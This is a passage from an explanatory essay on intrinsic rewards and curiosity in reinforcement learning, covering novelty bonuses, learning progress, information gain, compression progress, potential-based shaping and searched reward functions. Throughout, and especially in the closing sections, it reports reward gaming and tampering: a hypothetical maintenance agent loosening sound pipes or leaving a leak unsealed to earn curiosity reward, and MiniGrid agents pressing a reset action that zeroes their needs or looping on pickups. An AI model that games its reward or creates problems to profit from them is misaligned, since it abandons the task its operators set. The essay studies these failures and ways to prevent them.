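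OpenAI called RND "immune" to the noisy-television problem, but later work has weakened that claim. RND removes the randomness from the answer the agent must predict, but a television can still show the agent a stream of new pictures. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) put a noisy television in a small grid world and compared RND with SGCRL, a method that trains an agent to reach a given goal. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the television's room as the SGCRL agent, even after it had found the goal. The television reduced the RND agent's success rate only modestly, by about 11% from 90%, compared with about 8% from 98% for SGCRL. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration around such noise as an open problem, and proposes rewarding the agent for improvements in its predictions instead of for prediction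 errors.

### Who decides what counts as new?

Every method above compares descriptions of events. Someone has to choose the description, and that choice determines which novelties the agent can be rewarded for.

When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the harder maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Under that description, two robots at opposite ends of the maze looked identical if they were equally far from the goal. In the curiosity study, forward models that predicted raw pixels did badly in every environment, possibly because small irrelevant details dominated the errors. The features that identify the agent's own actions filter out such details, but they may also leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect, such as a slow leak that it did not cause.

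Suppose the data centre's operator describes each shift by the rooms the agent visited and the tools it used. Finding the leak may then not count as new, since the agent has been in that room with that wrench before. If the operator adds humidity readings, a floor that has gone from damp to dry becomes a new outcome. But an operator who thinks of recording humidity has already partly foreseen leaks. A novelty reward was supposed to make the designer's foresight unnecessary, but the designer still needs it to choose what to record.

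However, the designer only has to anticipate how useful results might differ from earlier ones, not the results themselves. That is easier than listing every fault in a building, and the maze experiments suggest that this foresight can be rough. Lehman and Stanley laid grids of 24 different sizes over the maze and treated all stopping points in the same square as identical. Only 4 of 960 runs failed to find a solution within 500,000 trials. The worst grid, with 16 squares, made the search about three times slower. Recording the robot's position 200 times during each trial, which produces a vast number of possible behaviours, did no significant harm. But this foresight offers no protection against useless differences in the same features.

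The choice of intrinsic reward matters as much as the choice of description. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated fruit fly without any task, using each of 20 intrinsic rewards in turn and keeping the network design, surroundings and amount of training the same. Some of the flies never turned, or turned in only one direction. The reward that produced the closest match to real flies was for learning a set of clearly distinguishable behaviours.

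### Novelty in language models

Much of the recent work applies these bonuses to large language models, usually to keep them from settling on one way of solving mathematics problems. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, raises the question of what counts as novelty for such a model. A robot's novelty can be judged by where it ends up, but a text can be new in its wording, its line of reasoning or its answer. *Count Counts* (2025) adds that the older bonuses transfer badly because responses vary in length and the number of possible continuations is enormous. Pseudo-counts from a probability model also take a lot of computation, so its method trains a network to estimate visit counts directly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes other attempts using RND, bonuses for rare final answers, and measures of novelty computed from the model's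 internal activity.

Researchers disagree about whether wrong answers should earn a novelty bonus. *ExTra* (2026) measures novelty by comparing numerical summaries of each response's meaning with those of earlier responses to the same question. It gives the bonus only to correct answers, to avoid rewarding varied failures. Like MAP-Elites, it pairs novelty with a test of usefulness. i-MENTOR, a method described in the survey, instead applies its prediction-error bonus selectively to incorrect attempts. The maze results lend some support to that choice, since the robots that led to a solution often looked like failures at first. But although a program can check whether an answer is correct, nothing in a wrong attempt shows whether it will lead to a solution. Both approaches also need a checker, so they reward new routes to answers that someone already knows how to verify.

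In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that most of this is not curiosity. A language model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so raising the randomness of its output, drawing many answers or searching a tree of possibilities produces variety without changing what the model would predict about the world. In their view, a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions during the current task, choose actions because it expects them to improve the predictions further, and keep the improvement after its working memory has been cleared. An open-ended agent must also choose for itself what to investigate.

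Their example is an agent studying a new material. A random agent generates many hypotheses and tests them in any order. A curious one works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment that best separates them, and uses the result to choose the next. By this standard, a bonus for perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's text is under that model's own predictions, rewards the wrong thing, because an unusual sentence about the material can earn the bonus even if the agent has learned nothing about it.

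Amayuelas and colleagues partly accept the objection that a language model already learns from the text in front of it. Such learning might satisfy their first two conditions, but it does not make the model seek out informative actions, and it is lost once the text is gone. They also propose tests for curiosity. In one, an agent chooses among several actions of similar value for the task. A curious agent should prefer the most informative action, and should lose that preference when researchers switch off the intrinsic reward.

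The distinction is useful for deciding what deserves the name, but it doesn't tell us which method discovers more. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves say that systems that search within problems set by people, such as the program-writing system AlphaEvolve, have made outstanding progress. Their conditions also don't require that the knowledge be worth having. The maintenance agent could meet all of them by loosening pipes in carefully chosen ways, predicting how fast each would drip, and recording the results.

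## Is it safer to pay for learning than for surprise?

Static stays surprising because an agent can't learn to predict it. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions, rather than for being wrong, would earn nothing from watching static. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a reward in 1991. Schmidhuber (2010) lists four parts of the system: a model that predicts or compresses what the agent experiences, a learning algorithm that improves the model, a reward for each improvement, and a separate reinforcement learner that chooses actions to earn that reward.

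### Learning progress

The simplest version compares the agent's average prediction error in two periods:

learning progress = average error in the earlier period − average error in the later period.

Suppose the maintenance agent watches three things each day: a corridor that never changes, a screen that shows 0 or 1 at random, and a pump whose pressure depends on its settings in a way the agent can learn. The pump's errors are invented.

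| | Error on day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Total reward for error | Total reward for falling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random screen | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Pump | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.24 | 0.60 |

Over five days, a reward for error adds up to nearly the same amount for the screen and the pump, and after that it is higher for the screen. A reward for falling error is zero for the screen, where the error never changes, and for the corridor, where there is no error left to remove. For the pump it is 0.32, then 0.16, 0.08 and 0.04, so the agent soon has reason to look elsewhere.

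This works only if the agent compares errors from the same kind of situation. When it turns from the screen to the corridor, its error drops from 0.25 to 0 although it has learned nothing. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner, who applied learning progress to robots in 2007, therefore kept separate error records for different kinds of situation. The agent can also exploit forgetting if it earns reward when its error falls but loses none when its error rises. It can forget how the pump works and earn another 0.60 for relearning it. Subtracting each rise in error from the reward prevents this, because the rewards then add up to the starting error minus the final one.

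### Information gain and compression progress

Information gain measures learning by how far the agent's beliefs move. The agent starts with a list of possible worlds and a probability for each. If q(w) is the probability of world w before an observation and p(w) the probability after it, then

information gain = Σ p(w) × log₂(p(w) / q(w)).

If the pump has four equally likely faults and a test rules out two of them, the probability of each remaining fault rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and the agent gains one bit of information. Another digit on the random screen doesn't change the agent's beliefs, so the agent gets no reward for seeing it.

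In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove that, for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, expected surprise equals expected information gain plus the entropy of the noise. For example, the one bit of surprise in a fair random binary digit is entirely noise.

Information gain is hard to calculate because few agents have an explicit list of possible worlds. Measuring learning progress usually requires retraining the model after each observation. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether a sequence model that adapts to the data in its input, without changing its weights, could provide the reward with less computation. They prove that no reward calculated from finitely many of such a model's predictions equals information gain in every environment. Their best candidate compares how well the model predicts the rest of a run with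 and without a given observation. It also rewards observations that only help predict what comes immediately afterwards. However, this reward approaches information gain as runs get longer if each experiment's outcome does not depend on the current state.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, uses a broader measure. The agent stores everything it has experienced and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. When it replaces an old compressor with a new one, it earns the number of bits saved:

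compression progress = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history),

where C is the cost of encoding the same history. Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that greatly reduces the bits needed to record falling apples. An agent in a dark room soon has nothing left to compress, and an agent facing white noise has nothing it can compress, so both get bored. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, add that a full accounting includes the length of the model itself, which information gain and learning progress usually leave out.

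An agent can still manufacture compression progress by setting itself a puzzle and then looking up the answer. Looks's *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* describes a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk in which an agent runs a random-number generator from a hidden *n*-bit starting value, or seed, and records 2ⁿ bits of output. The output looks random, so the agent has to store all of it. Then the agent looks up the seed and can regenerate the whole sequence from it. With a 20-bit seed, about a million stored bits shrink to 20 plus a short program. With a 30-bit seed, the agent saves about a billion bits. It can repeat the process with a longer seed.

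Looks points out that the trick fails if computing time is unlimited, because the compressor could then find the seed by trying them all. But Schmidhuber intended the reward for agents with limited computing power. Looks suggests weighting progress by the importance of the data, giving no credit for such sequences and some for books or faces. Someone would then have to decide which kinds of knowledge matter, which again requires foresight.

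### A test for exploration

Even without such tricks, an agent that maximises one of these rewards may not gather the best evidence available. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, by three Stanford researchers, proposes a way to test this using a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings.

At startup, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection mode immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but not when, and then turns the display off. Play mode doesn't reveal this but keeps the display running. Each time the display updates, the agent's button press selects a digit and a fair coin selects its colour. The agent observes the alarm in both modes and knows the display's rule in advance, so it can learn nothing from the display.

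The researchers compare two policies by asking whether the history recorded under one could substitute for the history recorded under the other. A decoder takes the first history and, with the help of random numbers, tries to produce histories with the same probabilities as the second policy's. It must work in every possible world without knowing which one is real. The error is

δ = min over decoders of [max over worlds of the distance between the reproduced and the real probabilities].

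The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same event, so it runs from 0 to 1. One policy explores at least as well as another if, given enough time to record its own history, it can reproduce any finite stretch of the other's to any required accuracy. It explores strictly better if the other cannot do the same for it.

An inspecting agent passes easily, because the decoder can imitate a playing agent by following that agent's rule for pressing buttons, tossing coins for the colours and copying in the alarm readings. The decoder cannot imitate an inspecting agent from a playing agent's history, because it would have to supply the startup answer. After any finite silence, a world where the alarm never rings and a world where it rings later have produced identical histories in play mode. The decoder must therefore answer with the same probabilities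 in both worlds, although the correct answers are opposite, so it will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. If a policy inspects with probability *s*, its error is (1 − *s*)/2, so any policy that sometimes skips inspection explores strictly worse than one that always inspects.

### Rewards that favour the display

With the visit-count bonus, an inspecting agent soon runs out of new things to see because its display is off. After startup, it observes the same blank signal at every step, except for a single possible alarm. Over 64 steps it can collect at most about 16.6 points, while an agent in play mode can keep producing new combinations of digit and colour and collect at least 19.5. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* proves that for any finite run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection. Over an endless run, every policy gets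 the same total bonus and the same average, so neither helps the agent choose.

A reward for surprise fails from the first step. The agent starts with a prior probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. In inspection mode, the startup observation then carries two bits of surprise, one from the answer and one from a random colour. In play mode, it is a random label that also carries two bits. The agent earns the same for the answer as for noise, and afterwards the active display adds one bit of surprise at every update. The agent therefore does best to skip inspection, however much it discounts later rewards.

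Empowerment rewards an agent for having influence over what it will observe. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and a later observation:

empowerment = max I(actions; later observation),

where the maximum is over ways of choosing the actions at random. In play mode the agent can choose the next digit, which gives it one bit of influence at each display update. In inspection mode it has none, so every policy that maximises discounted or average empowerment chooses play. The result makes sense, since empowerment measures control and the agent gives up control of the display to get the answer.

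Other rewards for variety fail in separate small environments. One rewards an agent for spreading its time evenly over different states. In a world with three states, this reward leads the agent to always choose a random move instead of a test that would reveal how the world works.

### When information gain falls short

Rewarding information gain leads to the right choice at the alarm in any finite run, and in any endless run where later rewards count for less. If the agent instead adds up undiscounted gains for ever, every policy earns exactly two bits, so the reward no longer favours inspection. This is because an agent that keeps playing eventually hears any alarm that rings, and long silence makes a future alarm ever less likely: after ten silent readings, the probability is 1 in 1,025. The agent's average uncertainty therefore shrinks towards zero, although at every moment it remains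 possible that the alarm has yet to ring.

Closely related rewards can give an agent more for learning less. One of them adds up the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* tests it in a world with four unknown bits, and so 16 equally likely possibilities. One action reveals all four bits at once. The true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen fall from 1/16 to 0, for a total change of 1.875. The other action reveals three of the bits one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Each revelation halves the possibilities, for a total change of 1, so the agent receives 3 even though it learns strictly less. Information gain rewards the first action more, giving it four bits and the second three.

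Compression progress can also miss useful evidence. Suppose a machine has two buttons. One reveals an unknown fact about the world as a 0 or 1, and the other produces a random digit. In both cases, the machine then repeats the first digit for ever. The histories look alike, so a compressor without information about which button is which gives no consistent advantage to the revealing one. The researchers prove that for any such compressor, in one of the two possible wirings, some policy that presses the uninformative button earns the highest possible total reward. A compressor that includes information about the wiring might do better.

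### Guarantees and their limits

Information gain rewards every strict improvement in exploration if the list of possible worlds is finite, the agent gives each a positive probability at the start, and it adds up its gains without discounting. The Brier reward, which sums the squared changes in the probabilities, has the same guarantee. On average, both totals depend only on the agent's beliefs at the start and the end, so splitting a lesson into smaller steps does not increase them, whereas it did increase the total of absolute changes. The guarantee also holds for some infinite lists, but only under further conditions that the alarm world does not meet.

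The researchers also construct a score that works for any collection of worlds, as long as the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step:

score = 1 − (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + w₃ℓ₃ + …).

Each ℓ is the error that remains when the policy's history, however long, is used to reproduce one experiment from an infinite list of those the agent could have run. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Any strict improvement in exploration reduces at least one error and increases none, so it raises the score.

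Such a score cannot determine which evidence matters most. In one example, the agent's first action reveals one of two unknown bits and makes the other permanently unavailable. The agent cannot learn both under any policy, so its choice depends on the weights given to each bit, which someone has to set.

There is also no program that can calculate the score for every policy. A policy could run some computer program and look at a hidden bit only if that program stops. Its score would be high if the program stops and low if it does not, so a general method for calculating the score would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. Calculating the score may still be manageable in restricted cases.

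Evidence that scoring policies this way works better in practice is mixed. The researchers calculated three-step policies for 22 small collections of worlds, then measured how well each policy's history could reproduce the hardest of 32,768 four-step plans. Minimising the average reproduction error beat the Brier reward in 18 collections, tied in two and lost in two. But an earlier comparison with success criteria fixed in advance produced no wins over Brier. The researchers calculated the policies directly from known probabilities, so the study does not show whether an agent could learn them.

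### Where the next discovery will be

The agent gets all these rewards after it has done the learning, too late to help it decide where to spend its effort. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from further work, and ask whether past progress predicts future progress.

They picture the shortest known description of some data as a line that falls whenever more computation uncovers a better one. Suppose the search has reached descriptions of complexity *t*, and the last breakthrough came at complexity *m*. Under two standard assumptions about which data an agent is likely to meet, the probability of another breakthrough is roughly

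2^−(t − m),

apart from a correction that depends on the logarithm of the data's length. If the search goes ten bits further without success, the chance falls by a factor of about a thousand. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. Under a third assumption, which favours data that a computer can produce quickly, the chance of another breakthrough is close to zero from the outset.

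The theory involves running times too long for any real computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran experiments in three simple programming systems. In each system, they ran every program up to a certain length for up to 100,000 steps. The largest experiment covered about 2.3 billion programs. As in the theory, the longer the search had gone without progress, the less progress remained on average.

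An agent could use this rule to drop a question that has stopped yielding anything. But the rule concerns averages over all possible data, and the researchers expect phenomena such as weather or living things to keep revealing new regularities at many levels. A designer who relied too heavily on the rule might steer the agent away from old, hard problems worth solving.

Zhu and Van Roy, who count only information that increases reward, write the least an agent needs for an expected reward of ρ as

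B(ρ) = min I(θ; A),

where θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and the minimum is over all ways of choosing an action A that earn at least ρ on average. The bandit problem that they call open-ended, with its endless supply of components, also shows how an agent should pace its learning. An untested component is worth −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A common method called Thompson sampling draws a random guess for each value from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if the guesses were true. About 16% of untested components get a positive guess. With 1,000 of them available, the agent switches on about 159 and can expect to lose 159 points, and the loss grows without limit as more become available.

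An agent that considers only the first 50 components avoids this loss but eventually runs out of useful things to learn. Zhu and Van Roy prove that the agent can keep learning if it starts with a few components and gradually considers more. The designer has to supply the schedule, and the theory so far covers only bandit problems, in which an action does not change the situation the agent faces next.

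### What the maintenance agent would learn

If the agent in the data centre earns reward for information gain, replacing a fan earns it nothing, because it already knows everything about that task. The damp patch it finds has eight equally likely sources, so tracing the leak gives it three bits. It spends four hours tracing the leak and one sealing it. When the agent loosens a sound pipe, the joint drips at one of four equally likely rates, so watching it gives two bits.

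| | Worth to the operator | Hours of work | Bits learned | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: replaces the fan | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B: finds and seals the leak | 40 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| C: loosens and tightens a pipe | −2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Rewarding learning improves on the bonus for new repairs in one respect, because if all 300 joints behave alike, the agent learns their drip rates from the first few and gains nothing by loosening the rest. But it can still earn reward by moving on to valves, pumps and combinations of faults, since it can learn something new from each.

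Adding the listed reward of 10 points for a fan does not fix the order. A then earns 5 points an hour. If each bit is worth *k* points, B earns 0.6*k* an hour and C earns 2*k*, so C earns more than B for any positive *k*. B overtakes A only when *k* is above 8.3, and C then earns more than 16 points an hour.

More accurate measures of learning would not help either, because the agent really does learn from C. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* requires a complete explorer to be able to reproduce the history of every possible policy, including one that loosens every pipe in the building. Zhu and Van Roy's measure would exclude the drip rates, but also everything the agent learns about the leak. Schmidhuber argues for prewiring curiosity on the assumption that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and he acknowledges that this ignores the possibility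 that curiosity does harm.

The agent also has no reason to finish B. It already knows that sealant stops leaks, so it learns nothing from the last hour of work. If it traces the coolant leak but leaves it unsealed, it earns 0.75 bits an hour instead of 0.6.

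## Can a bonus be bounded, or searched for, so that gaming it does not pay?

An agent that gets enough reward for new sights or new knowledge may maximize its reward by never finishing its task. A designer can try to prevent this by making the bonus cancel out over time, capping it, or searching for the reward function that leads to the best results. Each approach removes some of the incentive to game the bonus, but the experiments show that training can go wrong even when the agent gains nothing by gaming it.

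### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers often add small rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a practice called shaping. This easily goes wrong. For example, a robot that earns a point for each step towards a door and loses nothing for stepping away can earn points for ever by walking back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known shaping bugs to bonuses that lack a particular mathematical form.

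In this form, the designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher for squares nearer the door. The bonus for moving from *s* to *s′* is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the constant by which later rewards shrink at each step. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

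The potentials of the states in between each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot change where it started, so the bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The new reward therefore ranks all policies as the old one did, so the two are unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues.

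Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

A bonus that cancels out can still help an agent learn. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with such a bonus makes the same updates as an agent that gets no bonus but starts with the potential added to its estimates of each action's value. The bonus therefore influences what the agent tries early on, but not which policy is best.

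Suppose the operator of the data centre ignores discounting and sets the potential at 40 while all pipes are tight and dry, and at zero otherwise. The maintenance agent loses 40 points when it loosens a sound pipe and regains them when it tightens the pipe again, so creating this problem earns it nothing. But the agent also loses 40 points when a real leak starts. If it seals the leak, it regains the 40 points but loses them again at the end of the shift, when the potential returns to zero. The bonuses add up to −40 whether or not the agent seals the leak, so it does best to keep replacing fans, as it did under the original list.

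The operator could drop the final charge and let the agent keep the 40 points if the pipes are dry when the shift ends. Sealing the leak in five hours then earns 8 points an hour, replacing a fan earns 5, and loosening and tightening a pipe earns nothing, which is the right order. But this bonus changes the agent's goal, and an operator who has not thought of leaks cannot add it.

### Taking back a novelty bonus

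An ordinary novelty bonus does not cancel out, because its total depends on the agent's route. Suppose an episode lasts at most ten steps and ends early if the agent reaches a goal three steps away. The goal is worth 5 points and each new square is worth 1. An agent that goes straight to the goal earns 5 + 3 = 8 points, while one that wanders through ten new squares without reaching it earns 10. The combined reward is therefore higher for missing the goal than for going straight to it. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an introduction to the field, warns that intrinsic rewards may change the best policy because they need not have the potential-based form.

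Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and Wang (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, convert such bonuses into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the agent collects its bonuses as usual, then loses all of them, adjusted for discounting, at the last step of the episode. In the example, the direct route now earns 5 points and wandering earns none. The conversion requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. Forbes and colleagues report that their methods kept agents from settling on worse policies in two small grid worlds and could speed up training.

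The guarantee applies to the best policy, which training may not reach. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) tested the correction on five maps in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds in which the agent sees only a 7 × 7 window. They used three bonuses, based on visit counts, prediction error, and the randomness of the agent's choices. They trained agents with each bonus, with and without the correction, ten times per map.

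The correction had mixed results. On the hardest map, the agent had to find a key and unlock a door in a 16 × 16 grid. Only agents with the visit-count bonus learned to do this, in four of ten runs without the correction and six with it. On a map where the agent had to open two doors in order, agents with the same bonus succeeded in ten runs without the correction and seven with it.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also measured how far the agents differed from agents trained without a bonus in where they spent their time, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2. On an empty map, the correction increased the difference for the visit-count bonus from 0.42 to 0.79. They conclude that an agent may not train long enough for the theoretical guarantee to show in its behaviour. A difference was not always bad, since the agents without a bonus failed in two of ten runs on two of the maps and in every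 run on the hardest.

### A reward with a ceiling

Capping a bonus gives a weaker guarantee than cancellation, because a capped bonus can still favour some policies over others. But it can add at most a fixed amount, so gaming it should not be worth giving up the task. Metoyer (2026) tested this idea in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with a reward modelled on bodily needs such as hunger.

The agent has three needs: to see something new, to pick something up, and to open or close a door. Each need is a number *h* between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, grows slightly at every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The agent's total drive *D* is the sum of the squares, and its reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

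D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁.

The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Without discounting, the rewards over *T* steps add up to D₀ − D_T, because all the drives in between cancel. The final drive cannot be negative, so the total cannot exceed 0.75. With discounting, the total is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1)D_T.

The subtracted terms are never negative, so the cap still holds. But unlike the total potential-based bonus, this total depends on the policy. An agent earns more if it keeps its needs low along the way and at the end.

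Metoyer used this reward in DoorKey-8x8, a MiniGrid map where the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal at step *t* earns 1 − 0.9 × *t*/640, or about 0.98 for a typical shortest solution of 17 steps. The agents trained for 2 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

In some runs, an action that otherwise did nothing reset all three needs to zero. This is reward tampering, because it changes the information that the reward function uses. Taking this action at the start gives a reward of 0.75 but leaves little to collect afterwards. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step, it reaches 0.1 after 16 steps, and taking the action again at that point gives a reward of 3 × 0.1² = 0.03.

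An agent still earns more by solving the task. If it never reaches the goal, it can earn at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer sampled 200 layouts of the map and, at the growth rates used with the reset action, found a solution worth at least 1.46 on every one. The best solution found presses the reset once or twice and then goes to the goal.

The agents rarely learned to do this. With the reset action, they solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridorS3R1, another small MiniGrid task where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it. Replays of the failed DoorKey training showed agents collecting a reward of about 0.69 to 0.72, which is nearly the whole cap but less than half the reward for the best solutions.

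With PPO's standard settings, agents trained only on DoorKey's task reward solved it in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20, but adding both the needs and the reset action reduced it to 1. Metoyer then charged the agent for each press:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Mean success during training | Share of steps spent pressing, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 0.042 | 6.1% |
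| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 0.147 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.601 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.816 | 0% |
| No reset action | 20 of 20 | 0.901 | 0% |

With a penalty of 0.1, seven of the 20 agents still pressed at least once per episode, but all of them solved the task. The recovery surprised Metoyer, who had predicted only three successes. In a simplified version of the map, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so a modest penalty above that level was enough, but someone has to know which action to penalize.

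The cap did offer some protection against a simpler kind of gaming. When Metoyer gave agents a fixed, uncapped bonus for every pickup or door movement, all 20 learned to keep picking up the key, about 297 times per episode. Under the same training settings, none of the agents with the capped reward did this. However, with PPO's standard settings and faster-growing needs, up to 18 of 20 agents with the capped reward got stuck in such loops and lost points because their other two needs went unmet.

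### How training can miss the best policy

The proof that solving the problem yields the most reward compares complete policies. PPO instead adjusts its policy a little at a time, based on what the agent has just done, and it may never get from a poor policy to the best one.

Metoyer suggests an untested explanation for this. The agent has seven actions, so one that chooses at random presses the reset on about one step in seven, or 91 times in a full episode. That probably keeps its needs near zero and earns most of the cap by accident. The agent then has little left to learn from its needs except when to press. The goal reward is worth much more, but a near-random agent rarely gets it, because it has to find the key, the door and the goal in the right order. PPO also rescales each batch of feedback to a standard size. Each press brings relief immediately, so these frequent rewards may set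 the scale and leave the occasional success with little effect on learning.

The training records fit this account. Even late in training, the agents' choices were nearly as varied as random ones. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs with the reset action, typically for the first time after about 27,000 steps. In 77 of those runs it still ended up failing, and in only 7 of the 77 did it partly learn the task before its success declined. Most of the failing agents therefore never acquired a skill they could abandon for the reset button. They reached the goal by chance, but training didn't make them reach it reliably, whereas the language models in the text version of the boat race never tried a full lap.

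Metoyer could not isolate the effect of rescaling on the runs with a reset, because without rescaling, agents failed to learn DoorKey even from the task reward alone. All the tests used one learning algorithm on two small tasks. Metoyer also did not vary the setting that encourages the agent to act randomly, which could matter because the failed policies are so random. Metoyer wrote down all 23 of the study's hypotheses before the relevant runs, and the results did not support nine of them.

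Metoyer expected agents to learn faster if their needs kept growing back, but this was one of the predictions that failed. Most of the needs' benefit came from rewarding agents for the key and the door, which the designer had chosen because the task requires them. When the only need was to see something new, agents solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs at one growth rate and in none at another. Agents with a plain novelty bonus solved it in 17.

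### Searching for a reward

A search could replace the designer's choice of needs. In 2010, Satinder Singh and colleagues described this approach as an optimal-reward problem. It separates the designer's measure of success from the reward that the agent learns from:

r\* = the reward r for which an agent trained on r achieves the highest expected success.

The search evaluates each candidate reward by training an agent on it in a range of environments and measuring what the agent achieves. This is modeled on evolution, which selects animals by how well they reproduce but gives them drives such as hunger. The best reward can differ from the measure of success because real learners are limited. An agent that rarely succeeds by chance may learn faster if it is also rewarded for picking up keys, a reward that an agent with unlimited ability would not need.

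Searching for an open-ended reward is attractive because the designer needs a measure of success only during the search. The agent could then keep the same drives in situations where nobody has defined success. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a reward found this way works on a new task and whether it withstands a new exploit.

The search covered rewards with four needs: to see a new view, to pick up an object, to drop one, and to open or close a door or open a box. Each need had three numbers: its weight, how much the event relieves it, and how fast it grows back, so each candidate reward was a list of 12 numbers. Metoyer drew 120 candidates at random and another 120 using CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that gradually concentrates its samples around the best candidates so far. Testing each candidate three times on each of two tasks took 1,440 training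 runs, and choosing the winner from each method took another 120. The tasks were DoorKey and UnlockPickup, which also requires the agent to pick up a key and open a door.

Metoyer then trained new agents on KeyCorridorS3R2, a multi-door task that the search had not used. Mean training success is the agent's success rate averaged over all of training.

| Reward added to the task reward | Mean training success on the new task | Runs solved |
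|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of the random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of the CMA-ES search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

So the search found drives that helped on a task it had never used, though this was only one task and closely resembled the other two. The hand-designed needs did better at least partly because they rewarded only picking up a key and opening the locked door. The CMA-ES winner rewarded the first door the agent touched, and Metoyer suspects that the agent used up this reward before reaching the locked door. On UnlockPickup, the hand-designed needs counted any pickup and any door, and they scored only 0.073, compared with 0.349 for the CMA-ES winner.

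Metoyer retrained agents on DoorKey with the winner of the CMA-ES search, this time adding the free reset action. Mean training success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that other agents achieved with the task reward alone. The number of solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4. The capped needs were worth about 0.64 at the start of an episode, and the agents with the reset collected nearly all of it.

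The weights could be negative, so the search could have chosen a reward under which pressing the reset at the start would lose points. But no agent in the search could reset its needs, so such rewards had no advantage. Metoyer recommends including anticipated exploits, such as a reset, in the environments used for a search, but this still leaves out exploits that nobody anticipated.

### Learning what is interesting in mathematics

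A search can also produce a program rather than 12 numbers. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, used such a search to find a measure of which mathematical ideas are worth developing. Their test environment, FERMAT, starts with a few definitions and lets an agent combine them into new definitions and into conjectures that a theorem prover tries to settle. For example, the agent can turn the relation "x times z equals y" into "some z exists such that x times z equals y", which means that x divides y.

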